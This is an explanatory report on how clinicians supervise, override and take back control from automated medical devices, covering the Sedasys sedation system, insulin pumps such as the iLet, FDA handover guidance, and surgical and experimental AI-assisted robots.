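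| Situation | What Sedasys did | What the clinician could do |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen or breathing starting to fall (yellow alarm) | Paused propofol, then restarted it at a lower rate when the reading recovered | Give an extra dose after a caution |
| Low oxygen or no breathing (red alarm) | Stopped propofol | Restart it by hand once the alarm cleared, or give an extra dose despite a warning |
| Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure (red alarm) | Sounded the alarm and left the drug alone | Decide whether to stop the drug |
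| Patient not sedated enough | Nothing | Raise the rate, at most every 3 minutes, or give an extra dose, at most every 90 seconds |

Sedasys did not change the propofol dose when blood pressure fell, because the cause might be a reflex reaction, for which a lower dose might not be the right treatment. The device acted automatically only on readings that pointed fairly clearly to too much sedation. This is a good rule for any device that intervenes without a clinician's approval. Sensibly, the device also restarted by itself after a mild warning but needed a person to decide whether to restart it after a patient had stopped breathing.

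Stopping the infusion is a much better fallback for propofol than for norepinephrine, because the patient normally wakes up. In the main trial, colonoscopy patients on Sedasys recovered from sedation in 2.7 minutes on average. A patient who isn't breathing is still in danger during those minutes and needs someone who can open her airway and ventilate her.

### Extra doses during an alarm

Clinicians gave at least one extra dose of propofol in 267 of 347 colonoscopies (77%), and these doses supplied 27% of the propofol. Most were presumably routine adjustments, but the clinician could also override the alarm and give a dose after the device had stopped the infusion because the patient wasn't breathing. Only the 90-second lockout could block an extra dose.

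The trial data suggest a reason for this, even though more propofol is rarely what a patient needs when she has stopped breathing. Among the colonoscopy patients on Sedasys, 35% had a pause in breathing of more than 30 seconds, but only 5% had a significant fall in oxygen. A hard block during every such pause would have prevented extra doses in many patients whose oxygen was fine. A block that applied only when the patient was both low on oxygen and unresponsive would be easier to justify.

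The trial randomised 1,000 patients at eight centres in 2007. In the comparison group, a nurse gave the sedative midazolam and an opioid by hand. The main outcome combined how long and how far each patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%. For colonoscopy, the average was 17.8 percent-seconds with Sedasys and 98.8 with the usual method. For upper endoscopy, the averages were 38.6 and 60.2, a difference that chance could explain. Because the two groups received different drugs, the trial cannot separate the benefit of automatic control from the effects of the drug change.

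Twelve of 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, against 5 of 504 in the comparison group. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but the FDA was concerned because the nurses had no training in general anaesthesia. It approved the device in 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia provider was immediately available. The label also barred the person managing sedation from taking part in the procedure. The FDA therefore relied partly on a skilled person nearby to rescue the patient if stopping the drug was not enough.

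### Why Sedasys left the market

Ethicon launched Sedasys in October 2014 and abandoned it in March 2016. *Case study*, by the US federal statistics agency NCSES, attributes the failure to a lack of demand. It also mentions opposition from the American Society of Anesthesiologists and the small range of procedures it covered.

Sedasys was a poor investment for hospitals. According to Gapinski (2016), a journalist for a surgical trade magazine, it cost $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia provider. But the provider billed separately, while the hospital had to cover Sedasys supplies from its fixed payment for the procedure. A hospital could therefore pay up to $200,000 for a machine and then lose money on every use. The requirement that an anaesthesia provider be available made Sedasys even less attractive, and it was unclear whether "available" meant in the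 room or somewhere in the building.

The limits on dosing probably contributed too. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a review, gives three causes: Sedasys could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, its dosing schedule was too slow for short procedures, and it was restricted to moderate sedation. Procedures in the early feasibility studies averaged between six and seven minutes. With three minutes between increases, a clinician who had started too low could raise the rate only two or three times before the procedure ended.

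Ethicon denied that safety played any part in the decision. A Seattle hospital that had used the device in more than 8,000 procedures told Gapinski that the hospital had become more efficient, and that the company had described the withdrawal as purely economic. Sedasys had a recall in the most serious US class in 2015, but ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* gives the cause as disinfectants that degraded the plastic of the control unit, which is unrelated to automatic dosing. The FDA lists both of the studies it required after approval as terminated. Their results could have justified lifting the condition about anaesthesia providers, but without them nobody found out whether teams without such a provider could manage the rescues safely.

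### Insulin systems and the patient's own override

An iLet user enters her weight at the start and then announces each meal as "usual for me", "more" or "less". The device calculates the insulin. A comparison by ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, lists all the iLet's meal doses and correction doses (extra insulin to bring down high glucose) as automated. A separate ADCES fact sheet describes the glucose target, which can be 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, as the only setting a user can adjust. The user cannot give a manual dose or change an automatic one, and the device has no manual mode.

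A patient's doctor has little more authority over the iLet insulin pump's doses than the patient does, because the pump stores no background rates or correction factors for a doctor to program. The FDA's summary of the dosing software, reposted by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a system that needs no dose decisions from the user or the provider.

The main argument for this hard limit is that it prevents a frightened user with high glucose from stacking doses through the pump. The algorithm tracks the insulin it has delivered. The limit also spares users the carbohydrate counting and arithmetic that other systems require, which some people find difficult or exhausting.

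The argument against it is that she often has information the device lacks. She may be about to go running, or have a fever, or have just vomited the meal she announced. Training slides from Texas Children's Hospital listed no exercise mode and no way to suspend delivery. The first few days may be especially frustrating. *Transitioning to the iLet Bionic Pancreas System*, a leaflet from the manufacturer, Beta Bionics, says the iLet starts conservatively for most people and needs a few days to learn, especially for meals. If it gives too little insulin during that time, she can see her glucose rising but cannot top up the dose.

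A determined user can still get around the limit, and the workarounds may be more dangerous than an official override. She could announce a meal she doesn't intend to eat. The iLet would then immediately deliver about three quarters of its estimated meal dose, and the false announcement could also distort later meal doses, which the iLet bases on earlier ones. Or she could inject insulin with a pen. The iLet's estimate of active insulin counts only the doses it gave, so it might keep delivering insulin when she already has enough. The pump's calculations would include a manual dose given through the pump.

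Most insulin delivery systems other than the iLet let users give correction doses when they think they need them. Stony Brook Medicine (2023) compares the iLet with three that do, the MiniMed 780G, Control-IQ and Omnipod 5. Users of these three also enter the carbohydrate in their meals. 780G users can leave automatic control entirely, but they then need better glucose information than they had while supervising it. MiniMed's *Using the Bolus Wizard feature in Manual Mode* instructs them to test their blood with a meter before a correction dose rather than enter the sensor reading.

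Results are good for both designs. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review, cites data from over 100,000 users of the 780G, whose glucose was in the target range 72% of the time and too low 2% of the time. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a meta-analysis, found moderate improvements in long-term glucose control and time in range, without any correction doses from users. These figures do not show whether manual dosing helps, because the people and the comparisons differ. Averages also reveal little about the unusual days when an override would matter most.

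The iLet's limit is only partly justified by the standard suggested above for aircraft and drug limits. The device measures the individual patient, but it can't measure what she is about to do. A temporary "less insulin" setting would meet much of this objection without making stacking possible again, since it would only let her reduce a dose. Sedasys let the machine reduce doses, and there is a good case for letting insulin patients do so too. Too little insulin for too long is also dangerous, so the setting should expire by itself.

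### Returning to automatic control

The iLet's lack of a manual mode has one clear safety advantage. It avoids the wrong doses that a device can deliver when it switches from manual back to automatic control, even when every component works.

A simple controller shows how. The numbers are illustrative and not clinical. Suppose a pump delivers a drug that raises blood pressure, and the controller sets the rate from the error $e$, the target pressure minus the measured one:

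$$\text{rate} = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt$$

The first term responds to the present error. The second, the integral term, builds up for as long as an error persists, which lets the controller reach the rate a patient needs when her pressure is on target. In this example, $K_p = 0.1$ and $K_i = 0.02$ per minute. At the start the error is zero and the rate is 8, so the integral term must be supplying all 8.

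A clinician now switches to manual and sets the rate to 4 for five minutes, while the pressure stays 10 below target. If the software keeps updating the integral term in the background, the term grows by $0.02 \times 10 \times 5 = 1$, to 9. When she switches back to automatic, the first term contributes $0.1 \times 10 = 1$. The controller sets the rate to 10, which is two and a half times what she had chosen and higher than before she intervened.

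| What the software does with the integral term | Integral term on return | Rate on return |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it running | 9 | 10 |
| Freezes it | 8 | 9 |
| Resets it to match the manual rate | 3 | 4 |

Freezing the integral barely helps, because the frozen value still reflects the old rate. To avoid a jump, the software has to calculate the integral term from the clinician's rate, a method engineers call bumpless transfer. It subtracts the first term, 1, from her rate of 4 and sets the integral term to 3.

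Bumpless transfer doesn't keep the rate she chose for long, though. If the pressure stays 10 below target, the integral term grows by 0.2 every minute, and the rate is back at 8 after 20 minutes. If she wanted a lower rate because the patient is bleeding, she also has to lower the target. With the target 10 lower, the error is zero, and the software can set the integral term to 4 and hold the rate there.

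The clinician's last rate is not always the right starting point either. She may have turned the drug down briefly for a reason that has passed, and restarting at that lower rate would give the patient too little for several minutes. The safest design would probably display the rate at which automatic control will resume and let her change it first.

Real insulin systems face the same problem. The 780G's algorithm resembles this controller but adds a term for how fast glucose is changing and an allowance for insulin already given. Some pumps also block a badly timed return to automatic control. A user guide on FCC.report describes an insulin pump on which the user cannot turn on Auto Mode while a slow manual dose is still running. The FDA recommends that a device prompt the user, before automatic control resumes, to enter any treatment she gave in the meantime. This matters because resetting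 the integral corrects for the manual rate but not for a drug injected by hand.

### What the FDA recommends for handover

The FDA's nonbinding guidance is the most detailed official account of how a person and a closed-loop device should exchange control. Under the guidance, the fallback mode is part of the treatment. If a sensor comes loose, for example, the device can alert the user and continue at a predetermined rate. The user should then be able to take over without obstruction. Manufacturers should also consider how quickly users can react and whether they have access to the controls they need, and test whether users can do what the fallback mode requires.

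The device should display its current and past modes, how much treatment it has delivered, and the reason for any mode change. Like an autopilot's "bark before bite" warning, it should also alert the user when it is reaching the limits of what it can do, such as when the pump has been at its maximum rate for longer than expected and the patient still hasn't reached the target.

The record of past doses matters because good automatic control can hide a patient's decline. If a patient bleeds slowly, a controller can keep her blood pressure normal by giving more and more norepinephrine, so the blood pressure alarm stays silent. Without the controller, the falling pressure would trigger the alarm, or a nurse would notice having to raise the dose repeatedly. On a closed-loop device, the rising infusion rate may be the only early sign that the patient is getting worse.

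The FDA warns in its guidance that clinicians can lose situational awareness when devices make and carry out decisions for them, and it lists complacency and declining clinical skills as related hazards. Trainees should practise handling automation failures, missing alerts and rare emergencies, and the FDA suggests that they may need to experience their own complacency during training. A nurse who has missed a simulated failure because the screen looked normal is more likely to check the infusion rate next time.

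The most demanding recommendation applies when the instructions rely on a user to recognise a developing danger and step in. The manufacturer should then provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard, and a sentence in a manual telling the clinician to monitor the patient would not be enough. The FDA warns that errors caused by automation may not appear in a simulation, so some of this testing may have to take place during real use.

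The guidance is less definite about manual control. It says training should cover how to leave an automatic mode when the treatment seems wrong, which assumes that the user can leave it. But it does not recommend that every device offer manual dosing, and a system like the iLet can meet much of the guidance without offering it.

For engineering detail, the FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, the international standard for developing closed-loop controllers, or an equivalent method. The table pairs the clauses the FDA cites from the 2020 edition with the agency's own recommendations.

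| Subject | Clause of IEC 60601-1-10 | What the FDA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and technical description | 5.1 and 5.2 | Explain the device well enough for users to recognise when it is reaching its limits |
| Usability | 6.1 | Make the mode, the dose and the patient's state clear |
| Alarms | 6.2 | Evaluate any alert that serves as a safeguard as part of the alarm system |
| Data logging | 6.3 | Record system variables, mode changes, user inputs and the number of clinician interventions |
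| Fallback mode | 3.11 and 8.2.2.3 | Detect unsafe conditions and let the user take over safely |
| Response of the system | 8.2.2.6 | Specify measures such as how fast the patient reaches the target and how far the treatment overshoots it |
| Disturbances | 8.2.3.2 | Identify what could upset control, including other treatments |

The log is meant to let investigators find the cause of a failure or injury. A count of interventions would help little unless the log also showed what the clinician changed and what the device did next. In the controller example, an investigator would need the manual rate of 4, the jump to 10 and the integral term that produced it. If the log showed only the blood pressure and two mode switches, she could easily blame the clinician for a surge that the software caused.

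## Cleared surgical robots that carry out a plan

Surgical robots on the US market leave more to the clinician than a closed-loop pump, which calculates each dose from the latest reading. Most move only when the surgeon moves them, and the few that cut by themselves follow a plan she has approved. Knowing what the robot should do next helps her recognise a wrong movement. The steps after she stops the robot can be harder, especially if a bone is half cut and the patient's leg is still fixed to the machine.

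### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues searched three FDA databases in March and December 2023 for surgical robots cleared since 2015. They counted devices with a computer-controlled mechanism for moving or positioning an instrument that enters the body. This excluded robotic radiotherapy, which needs no incision, and navigation systems with no moving parts. They identified 49 robots from 37,981 records. Of these, 42 (86%) were at Level 1, four (8%) at Level 2 and three (6%) at Level 3. The table lists the seven robots above Level 1.

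| Robot | Level | What it does automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Senhance | 2 | Moves the camera during keyhole surgery |
| CorPath GRX | 2 | Makes set movements that help a doctor steer instruments through blood vessels |
| AquaBeam | 2 | Removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| TMINI | 2 | Corrects for the surgeon's hand movements in a handheld tool for knee surgery |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa | 3 | Proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide |
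| TSolution One | 3 | Mills bone for a knee or hip implant |
| ARTAS iX | 3 | Harvests hair follicles for transplant, adjusting for the patient's movement |

Going by these descriptions, only AquaBeam, TSolution One and ARTAS remove tissue while the surgeon watches. The review counts robot models, not operations, so we can't infer from the 86% what share of robotic surgery is at Level 1. One researcher did all the screening, and each robot's grade reflects its most autonomous function, even if surgeons rarely use it.

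Six of the seven robots at Levels 2 and 3 had clinical test data, but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1 did. The reviewers note that surgeons manage the risk of the more autonomous robots by deciding which automatic actions to allow. They doubt this will be enough at higher levels.

More robots have reached the market since the review. One of Agler's examples is Moon Surgical's Maestro, which recognises surgical instruments in the camera image and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred. Senhance's Level 2 grade was partly due to its automatic camera, so Maestro would probably get the same grade. Although the camera doesn't cut anything, it can move away from a bleeding vessel when the surgeon needs to see it, so she notices the bleeding later. Agler's other example, a function of Covidien's Touch Surgery Aide, only marks on the screen where an instrument left the view. If the mark is wrong,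 the surgeon can ignore it.

MedTech Dive (2026) reports the clearance of Medtronic's Stealth AXiS for spine, cranial, and ear, nose and throat procedures, and the launch of a handheld Mako for knees. Newer robots are not necessarily more autonomous. Innolitics' *TMINI Miniature Robotic System* describes a later version of TMINI in which the handheld tool places pins in the bone, and mechanical guides then attach to the pins to direct the cuts. The surgeon can see a guide's position and reject it before cutting anything.

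### A robot that mills bone

TSolution One is the successor to Robodoc, which surgeons first used in 1992. Jung (2016) lists the main safety requirements that a surgeon defined for Robodoc. No single hardware failure or system error should make the software lose control of the robot's motion. The cutter should stay within preset bounds, and the robot should stop if the cutting force rises well above what the job requires.

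The force requirement protects against some errors without waiting for a human to react. It probably protects soft tissue less well, because a tendon resists a cutter less than bone does. In *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*, Liow, Chin and colleagues (2017) describe their Singapore hospital's use of the robot and note that it cannot tell one tissue from another. The surgeon has to keep soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the robot, so she may need to stop it as part of ordinary supervision, even when it is working properly.

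Before the operation, the surgeon plans it on a workstation by choosing an implant and positioning it on a three-dimensional model of the patient's bones, which takes 15 to 20 minutes. In the operating room, the team puts pins into the thigh bone and shin bone and connects them rigidly to the robot. The surgeon then records the positions of landmarks on the bones so that the software can match the plan to the leg, a step called registration. Once she starts the arm, it makes all the cuts.

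TSolution One seems closer to Level 2 than Level 3 by Lee and colleagues' own definitions. They describe a Level 3 robot as one that proposes strategies and updates them during surgery, but Liow and colleagues complain that TSolution One does not allow changes to the plan once the operation begins.

According to Liow and colleagues, the surgeon keeps control of the cutter through a manual override button. Emergency stop buttons normally latch, staying pressed until someone releases them, so a slipped finger cannot restart the machine. After a stop, the patient's leg is still pinned to the robot and has a tourniquet around the thigh, so the team cannot wait long before acting. The stop must also turn off the cutter, as it would a live electrode, because a cutter spinning in one place would heat the bone.

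Resuming depends on whether the bone has moved. If it has, the plan no longer matches the leg, and a robot following it would cut in the wrong place. Before cutting, the team attaches monitors to detect such movement. If the team cannot match the plan to the leg again, the surgeon has to detach the leg from the robot and finish with a conventional saw and cutting guides.

The surgeon also shares practical control with an employee of the manufacturer, THINK Surgical, who attends the operation to run the robot and fix technical problems. The surgeon can stop a cut without the employee but may need the employee's help to restart it.

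With another active robot, a surgeon who dislikes one part of the plan can change that part and keep using the robot instead of abandoning the plan. In *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, a 2026 study of knee replacements, the robot milled bone according to either the original plan or one that the surgeon had revised during the operation.

### A waterjet that follows the surgeon's contour

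AquaBeam uses a waterjet to remove excess prostate tissue that blocks urine flow, a treatment called Aquablation. The surgeon views the prostate on live ultrasound, identifies landmarks, and sets the angles, width and depth of the cut. In a letter to a US insurance contractor, the manufacturer, PROCEPT BioRobotics (2022), says surgeons choose contours that avoid the bladder neck, the ejaculatory ducts and the urinary sphincter. A motor then moves the waterjet along the contour. An arm clamped to the bed rail holds the handpiece rigidly, so if the patient moves, the contour may no longer line up with the prostate.

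The surgeon starts the jet by pressing a foot pedal. The FDA's summary, which Innolitics' *AQUABEAM System* (2017) reproduces, does not specify what happens when she releases it. The summary's list of bench tests includes the probe's stroke, speed and sweep angle, but not how quickly cutting stops. PROCEPT may have measured the stopping time as part of another test. Publishing it would still be useful, because supervisors and hospitals need it to judge whether an override can work in time.

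The FDA requires training for waterjet systems like AquaBeam to cover how to "override or stop resection". New AquaBeam surgeons practise on a planning simulator and on cadavers or similar models, then operate with a trained supervisor until they are proficient. The training requirement still applied when the FDA cleared AquaBeam again in June 2026, and Innolitics' *AQUABEAM Robotic System* (2026) records no change in the technology.

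The surgeon can also intervene without stopping the cut, and pilots have similar intermediate settings. Buttons on the motor unit raise or lower the pump's power, so she can weaken the jet if she is worried about its depth but not about the whole cut.

A surgeon who sees AquaBeam's automatic cut going wrong has less time to react than she would in the usual operation with an electric loop. In the trial that supported AquaBeam's first US authorisation, which randomised 181 men, cutting took an average of 3.9 minutes with AquaBeam and 27.4 minutes with the loop. Complications that met the trial's safety definition were less common with AquaBeam (25% against 40%), mainly because fewer men had semen flow backwards into the bladder.

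Finishing by hand is easier with the waterjet robot than with the bone-milling robot, because surgeons often do part of the waterjet procedure by hand anyway. *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia*, a study of Italian patients, describes the usual sequence. After the first pass, the surgeon decides whether enough tissue remains to need another, then clears loose tissue with a resection loop and stops the bleeding with electric current or a laser. The jet cuts without heat, so it doesn't seal blood vessels. A surgeon who stops it halfway may therefore still have bleeding to control, but the tools for that are already in the room.

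### A boundary that resists the surgeon's hand

With Mako, the surgeon approves a plan based on a CT scan and then moves the cutting tool herself. The manufacturer's guide to an older version, the *RIO® Technical User Guide*, describes the arm as providing "software-defined spatial boundaries", which the surgeon feels as resistance.

The surgeon can adjust the plan before cutting, which is the easiest time to change a boundary. One surgeon told the American College of Surgeons in 2025 that he makes these adjustments in the final stages of planning, and that the arm then moves within the range he has set. If the surgeon finds during the cut that the boundary leaves diseased bone behind, the options are to change the plan or remove the rest with an ordinary instrument. Pushing harder is a poor way to override a haptic boundary, because the tool could jump forward if the resistance suddenly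 gave way.

Stopping a robotic saw involves both the arm and the blade. A surgeon at the Florida Orthopaedic Institute (2018) describes a saw, apparently a Mako, with a trigger under his index finger. The first press brings the saw into the plane of the cut, and the second starts the blade. If a surgeon stops moving her hand, the saw stops advancing, but the blade may keep running until she also shuts off its power.

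While cutting, the surgeon watches a monitor more than the knee. The monitor shows the blade's position as calculated by the software and removes green shading as bone comes away. If registration is wrong, the blade can appear correctly placed on the screen while cutting the wrong bone, and the boundary will be off by the same amount. The surgeon may notice the error by checking the knee itself.

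Converting to manual surgery should be fairly simple, because the surgeon is already holding the tool and has the knee exposed. Another surgeon in the American College of Surgeons article uses his robot only to place cutting guides, then makes every cut by hand. For a different knee robot, Zimmer Biomet's *ROSA Knee with OptimiZe User Manual Surgical Technique* has separate sections on emergencies and on going back to standard instruments. Separating them makes sense, because the surgical team has to make the patient safe before finishing the operation.

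### Holding a control or pressing a stop button

A hold-to-run control lets the device move only while someone keeps holding it, like the trigger on a power drill. A press-to-stop control lets the device run until someone presses it. TSolution One's override button appears to be a press-to-stop control. Mako requires the surgeon's hand to keep moving, which has much the same effect as a hold-to-run control. *Alignment options and robotics in total knee arthroplasty* draws this distinction between semi-active robots, which need constant input from the surgeon, and active robots, which cut independently once the surgeon has exposed the joint.

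| Situation | Hold-to-run | Press-to-stop |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon turns away and lets go | The device stops | The device continues |
| She turns away but keeps her foot or hand in place | The device continues | The device continues |
| She sees an error | She lets go | She has to find and press the button |
| Her foot slips off for a moment | The device stops unnecessarily | The device continues |
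| A colleague sees the error first | He has to tell her, or use another control | He can press the button if he can reach it |

Suppose a cutter is moving at 2 mm/s, and a nurse asks the surgeon a question. She looks away for 3 s, and at the start of that time a tendon slips into the cutter's path. When she looks back, she needs another second to react. With press-to-stop, the cutter travels 8 mm before she stops it. With hold-to-run, if she lets go as she turns and the device stops within 0.2 s, it travels 0.4 mm. But if she keeps her foot on the pedal while she talks, it travels about 8 mm again. (These numbers are invented.)

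A hold-to-run control therefore protects against some distractions, but it cannot detect whether the surgeon is paying attention, because she can keep her foot on the pedal while thinking about something else. With Mako, the surgeon has to do more, because the tool makes no useful progress unless she keeps steering it.

Another problem is that a startled person may clench her hand instead of opening it. Many industrial robots use a three-position switch for this reason. The robot can move only while the operator holds the switch halfway in, and it stops if she lets go or squeezes hard.

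Holding a control also becomes tiring. In a patent filing for THINK Surgical, Shen, Mun and colleagues describe a system, intended partly to reduce fatigue, that alerts the user when the cutting path comes near a critical region and continues only after she acknowledges the alert. She would need to pay attention mainly where a mistake matters most, and the robot would wait if she were distracted when an alert came. The system would work less well if alerts came so often that she acknowledged them by habit. The filing does not show that any robot on sale works this way.

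The choice of control should depend partly on how long the automatic phase lasts and whether an accidental stop is harmless. Holding a pedal down for the four minutes of an average waterjet cut is reasonable, but doing so through long stretches of bone milling would be harder. A pause of a few seconds in bone milling is usually harmless, but a hold-to-run control would be clearly unsuitable for a norepinephrine pump, where an accidental stop could harm the patient. A robot that cuts tissue by itself should probably have a hold-to-run control for the surgeon and a separate stop button within reach of other staff, who may see a problem the surgeon has missed.

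### Faults, injuries and abandoned operations

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016), the best-known study of what goes wrong with surgical robots, analysed 10,624 reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Instruments operated in unintended ways in 8.6% of the reports, and system errors accounted for 5%. The surgical team switched to a non-robotic technique in 7.3% and restarted the system in 3.1%.

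These are percentages of reports, not operations, and hospitals do not report every event. Most of the robots also copied the surgeon's hand movements, as da Vinci does. The study is therefore useful for understanding how machines fail, but it shows little about how well surgeons supervise a robot that is carrying out a plan.

*Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 clinical studies and found abandoned robotic operations only with active robots, which cut by themselves. One reason may be that active robots depend on rigid fixation and a fixed workspace. Another may be that a surgeon who switches from a Mako robot to an ordinary saw doesn't think of the robotic operation as abandoned, so nobody records it.

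In the largest series of abandonments, surgeons abandoned the robot in 22 cases. One of the review's tables gives a total of 62 operations, but the percentages in another fit a total of 100, as does the 22% abandonment rate that Liow and colleagues quote. Two abandonments happened during planning, five after anaesthesia but before the first incision, five after the surgeon had exposed the joint, and ten after milling had begun, when the surgeon had to continue from bone that the robot had partly cut.

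In a smaller trial by Liow's group, surgeons abandoned the robot in 3 of 31 knees, one because of a motor error and two because of problems with the workspace around the shin bone. In a third study, surgeons abandoned 1 of 70 operations because of a defective registration marker. All four cases involved technical trouble, so the abandonment rate is a poor measure of how often surgeons overrule a robot that is working normally. Temporary stops, after which the surgeon lets the robot continue, would be more informative, but the review has no count of them.

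Injuries also appear more common with active robots. The review counted eight injuries. Seven, including a torn patellar tendon and a damaged nerve, occurred among 82 operations in two studies of active robots. The other occurred among 111 operations with a robot that the surgeon guided by hand. The comparison is weak because the count covers only three studies and omits a trial with 975 active-robot knees. It fits the concern about a robot that cannot recognise a tendon, but the review does not establish that the cutter caused each injury.

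Conversion carries its own risk. Liow and colleagues report that 3.2% of their patients needed early revision surgery because of technical errors after the team abandoned the robot. In one patient, the shin component was too far to the outer side, and surgeons had to revise it after 20 months. If the percentage refers to the same 31 knees, it represents one of the three patients whose operations the team converted. That is far too few to give a rate, but it is a good reason to rehearse conversion from a half-finished cut as well as from an untouched knee.

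## Experimental robots that share control with the surgeon

Some experimental robots choose their movements as they go, so a surgeon has no approved plan to check them against. Researchers are testing ways for the surgeon to steer such a robot, give it control for part of a task and take control back. Most of this work uses plastic models, simulations or animal tissue.

### Correcting a robot in words

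*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of software of the same name on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. The software controlled a surgical robot that clipped and cut the tubes connecting the gallbladder to the body, a task with 17 steps. The robot succeeded on all eight without human help, and none had appeared in its training data. Removing a gallbladder also involves detaching it from the liver, so the test covered only part of the operation, although a ZME Science headline called it a full one.

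Eight successes in a row are encouraging, but they do not rule out a high failure rate. A robot that succeeds 69% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts.

The software consists of two neural networks, which roboticists call policies. The high-level policy produces instructions in words, and the low-level policy turns them into movements. According to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), the high-level policy always produces both a task instruction and a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also sets a flag. The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag is true and the task instruction if it is false.

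The researchers trained the robot to recover by deliberately putting it in bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and demonstrating how to correct them. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same part of the operation, contains over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, including such recoveries. In one video on the project's website, the clip applier approaches both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirects it to one.

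SRT-H corrected itself six times per operation on average, or about once every three steps, according to ZME Science. This makes supervision harder because a surgeon would see several wrong movements that the robot was about to fix by itself. Stopping it each time would interrupt the operation needlessly, but if she got used to waiting, she could wait too long when the robot wasn't going to recover. The high-level policy correctly flagged whether something was wrong 95% of the time, but picked the right correction from 18 possible ones only 70% of the time.

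The low-level policy takes its instructions in ordinary words, so a surgeon can also give corrections by speaking, and the spoken instruction replaces the software's own. Typed text could presumably do the same. This is a good way to correct small errors because the robot adjusts its position and carries on, and the surgeon doesn't have to take the controls or finish a half-completed step.

A spoken correction leaves the robot moving, though, and the result depends on the low-level policy responding correctly to the words. Saying "move the right gripper away from me" takes about two seconds, during which a tool travelling at 2 mm/s moves 4 mm.

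A spoken correction also doesn't cancel the robot's task. Suppose the robot is about to clip the wrong tube and the surgeon tells it to move the gripper away. Once the gripper has moved, the flag may return to false, and the robot may head for the same tube again. MCAS similarly reactivated after the pilots' corrections on the Lion Air flight. A robot that accepts spoken corrections therefore needs a stop control that acts below both policies, like the kidney robot's, and a way for the surgeon to cancel the task. The eight trials could not test any of this, because nobody intervened.

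### Lending control of a guidewire

In mechanical thrombectomy, a treatment for stroke, a doctor threads a wire and tubes through the arteries, usually from the groin, to remove a clot from the brain. The doctor steers the tip of the wire by pushing, pulling and rotating the other end. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues tested several ways of dividing this work between a clinician and an AI.

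The 13 participants were ten radiologists who specialise in such procedures, one trainee in general interventional radiology and two medical students. The group was small, but the UK had only 123 of these specialists in 2025. The participants guided a wire through a 3D-printed model of one patient's arteries while watching it on live X-ray. They started in the aortic arch, the bend in the main artery above the heart, and had four minutes to reach one of two branches of the right carotid artery in the neck, about 42 cm away.

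The researchers trained the AI by trial and error, entirely in simulation. Its inputs were the positions of three points near the tip of the wire, the location of the target, and its recent positions and last action. It had no map of the arteries. The researchers then connected it to the real robot without further training.

| Mode | What the AI did | What the clinician did | Reached the target |
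|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Moved the wire by hand | 100% |
| Direct robot control | Nothing | Drove the robot from a control room | 95% |
| AI advice | Displayed a recommended movement | Drove the robot | 92–97% |
| AI translation | Pushed and pulled the wire | Rotated it | 38% |
| AI rotation | Rotated the wire | Pushed and pulled it | 92–97% |
| Delegation on a fixed section | Made both movements between two set points | Drove the rest of the way | 92% |
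| Delegation at will | Made both movements whenever the clinician chose | Drove the rest of the way | 97% |
| Full autonomy | Made both movements throughout | Nothing | 23% |

The researchers measured success, time to reach the target, and how often the wire entered a wrong branch, and used questionnaires to assess workload, usability and preference. They tested full autonomy separately, in 200 runs without participants. The same AI had succeeded 81% of the time in simulation.

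Fischer and colleagues conclude that sharing control can make an imperfect AI clinically usable. The difference between 23% and 97% shows how much the clinicians helped, but the AI's contribution is less clear, because clinicians succeeded in 95% of runs when they drove the same robot without it. A clinician who can take over at any time should do about as well as she would alone, even if the AI is poor. Each participant made only six delegated runs across both versions, so the gap between 92% and 97% is probably about two runs.

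Delegation didn't save time either. The median time was 72 seconds with delegation and 64 seconds with direct robot control, a difference that chance could explain. The median by hand was 29 seconds, but participants always did the manual runs last, when they had practised most on the model. Clinicians rated their workload lowest with delegation, but the differences between individual modes were not statistically significant. Eight of the 11 clinicians who answered the questionnaire still ranked manual control first.

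When clinicians drove the robot themselves, they typically entered a wrong branch once per successful run, but they backed out and continued. The AI working alone never recovered from a wrong branch. Much of the benefit of having a clinician therefore came from recovering after errors, which did not require perfect steering.

### Which movement the clinician keeps

In the AI translation mode, the AI pushed and pulled the wire while the clinician rotated it. This gave the clinician some control, but not the kind needed for an override. Runs failed when the AI trapped the wire in a wrong branch, because rotating the wire could not pull it back out. Participants could not predict when the AI would push, and it sometimes advanced the wire before they had finished turning it. Six of the 11 clinicians ranked this mode last.

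With the roles reversed, more than 90% of runs with the same AI succeeded. Clinicians said keeping control of pushing and pulling let them slow down or stop before an important fork. They could also wait for the AI to turn the tip the right way and then advance it themselves. They needed no special button or change of mode to stop, because the wire advanced only when they pushed it.

This suggests that when a clinician and a machine divide the movements of an instrument, the clinician should control the movement that takes it into and out of danger. The rule may not apply everywhere. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which mixed teams always succeeded, and had fewer collisions, when people held the tissue with grippers and the AI controlled the cautery tool, which burns tissue. Participants had found the cautery tool about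 twice as demanding to control. But mistakes in a simulation injure nobody, so I would not give an AI the more dangerous tool on this evidence.

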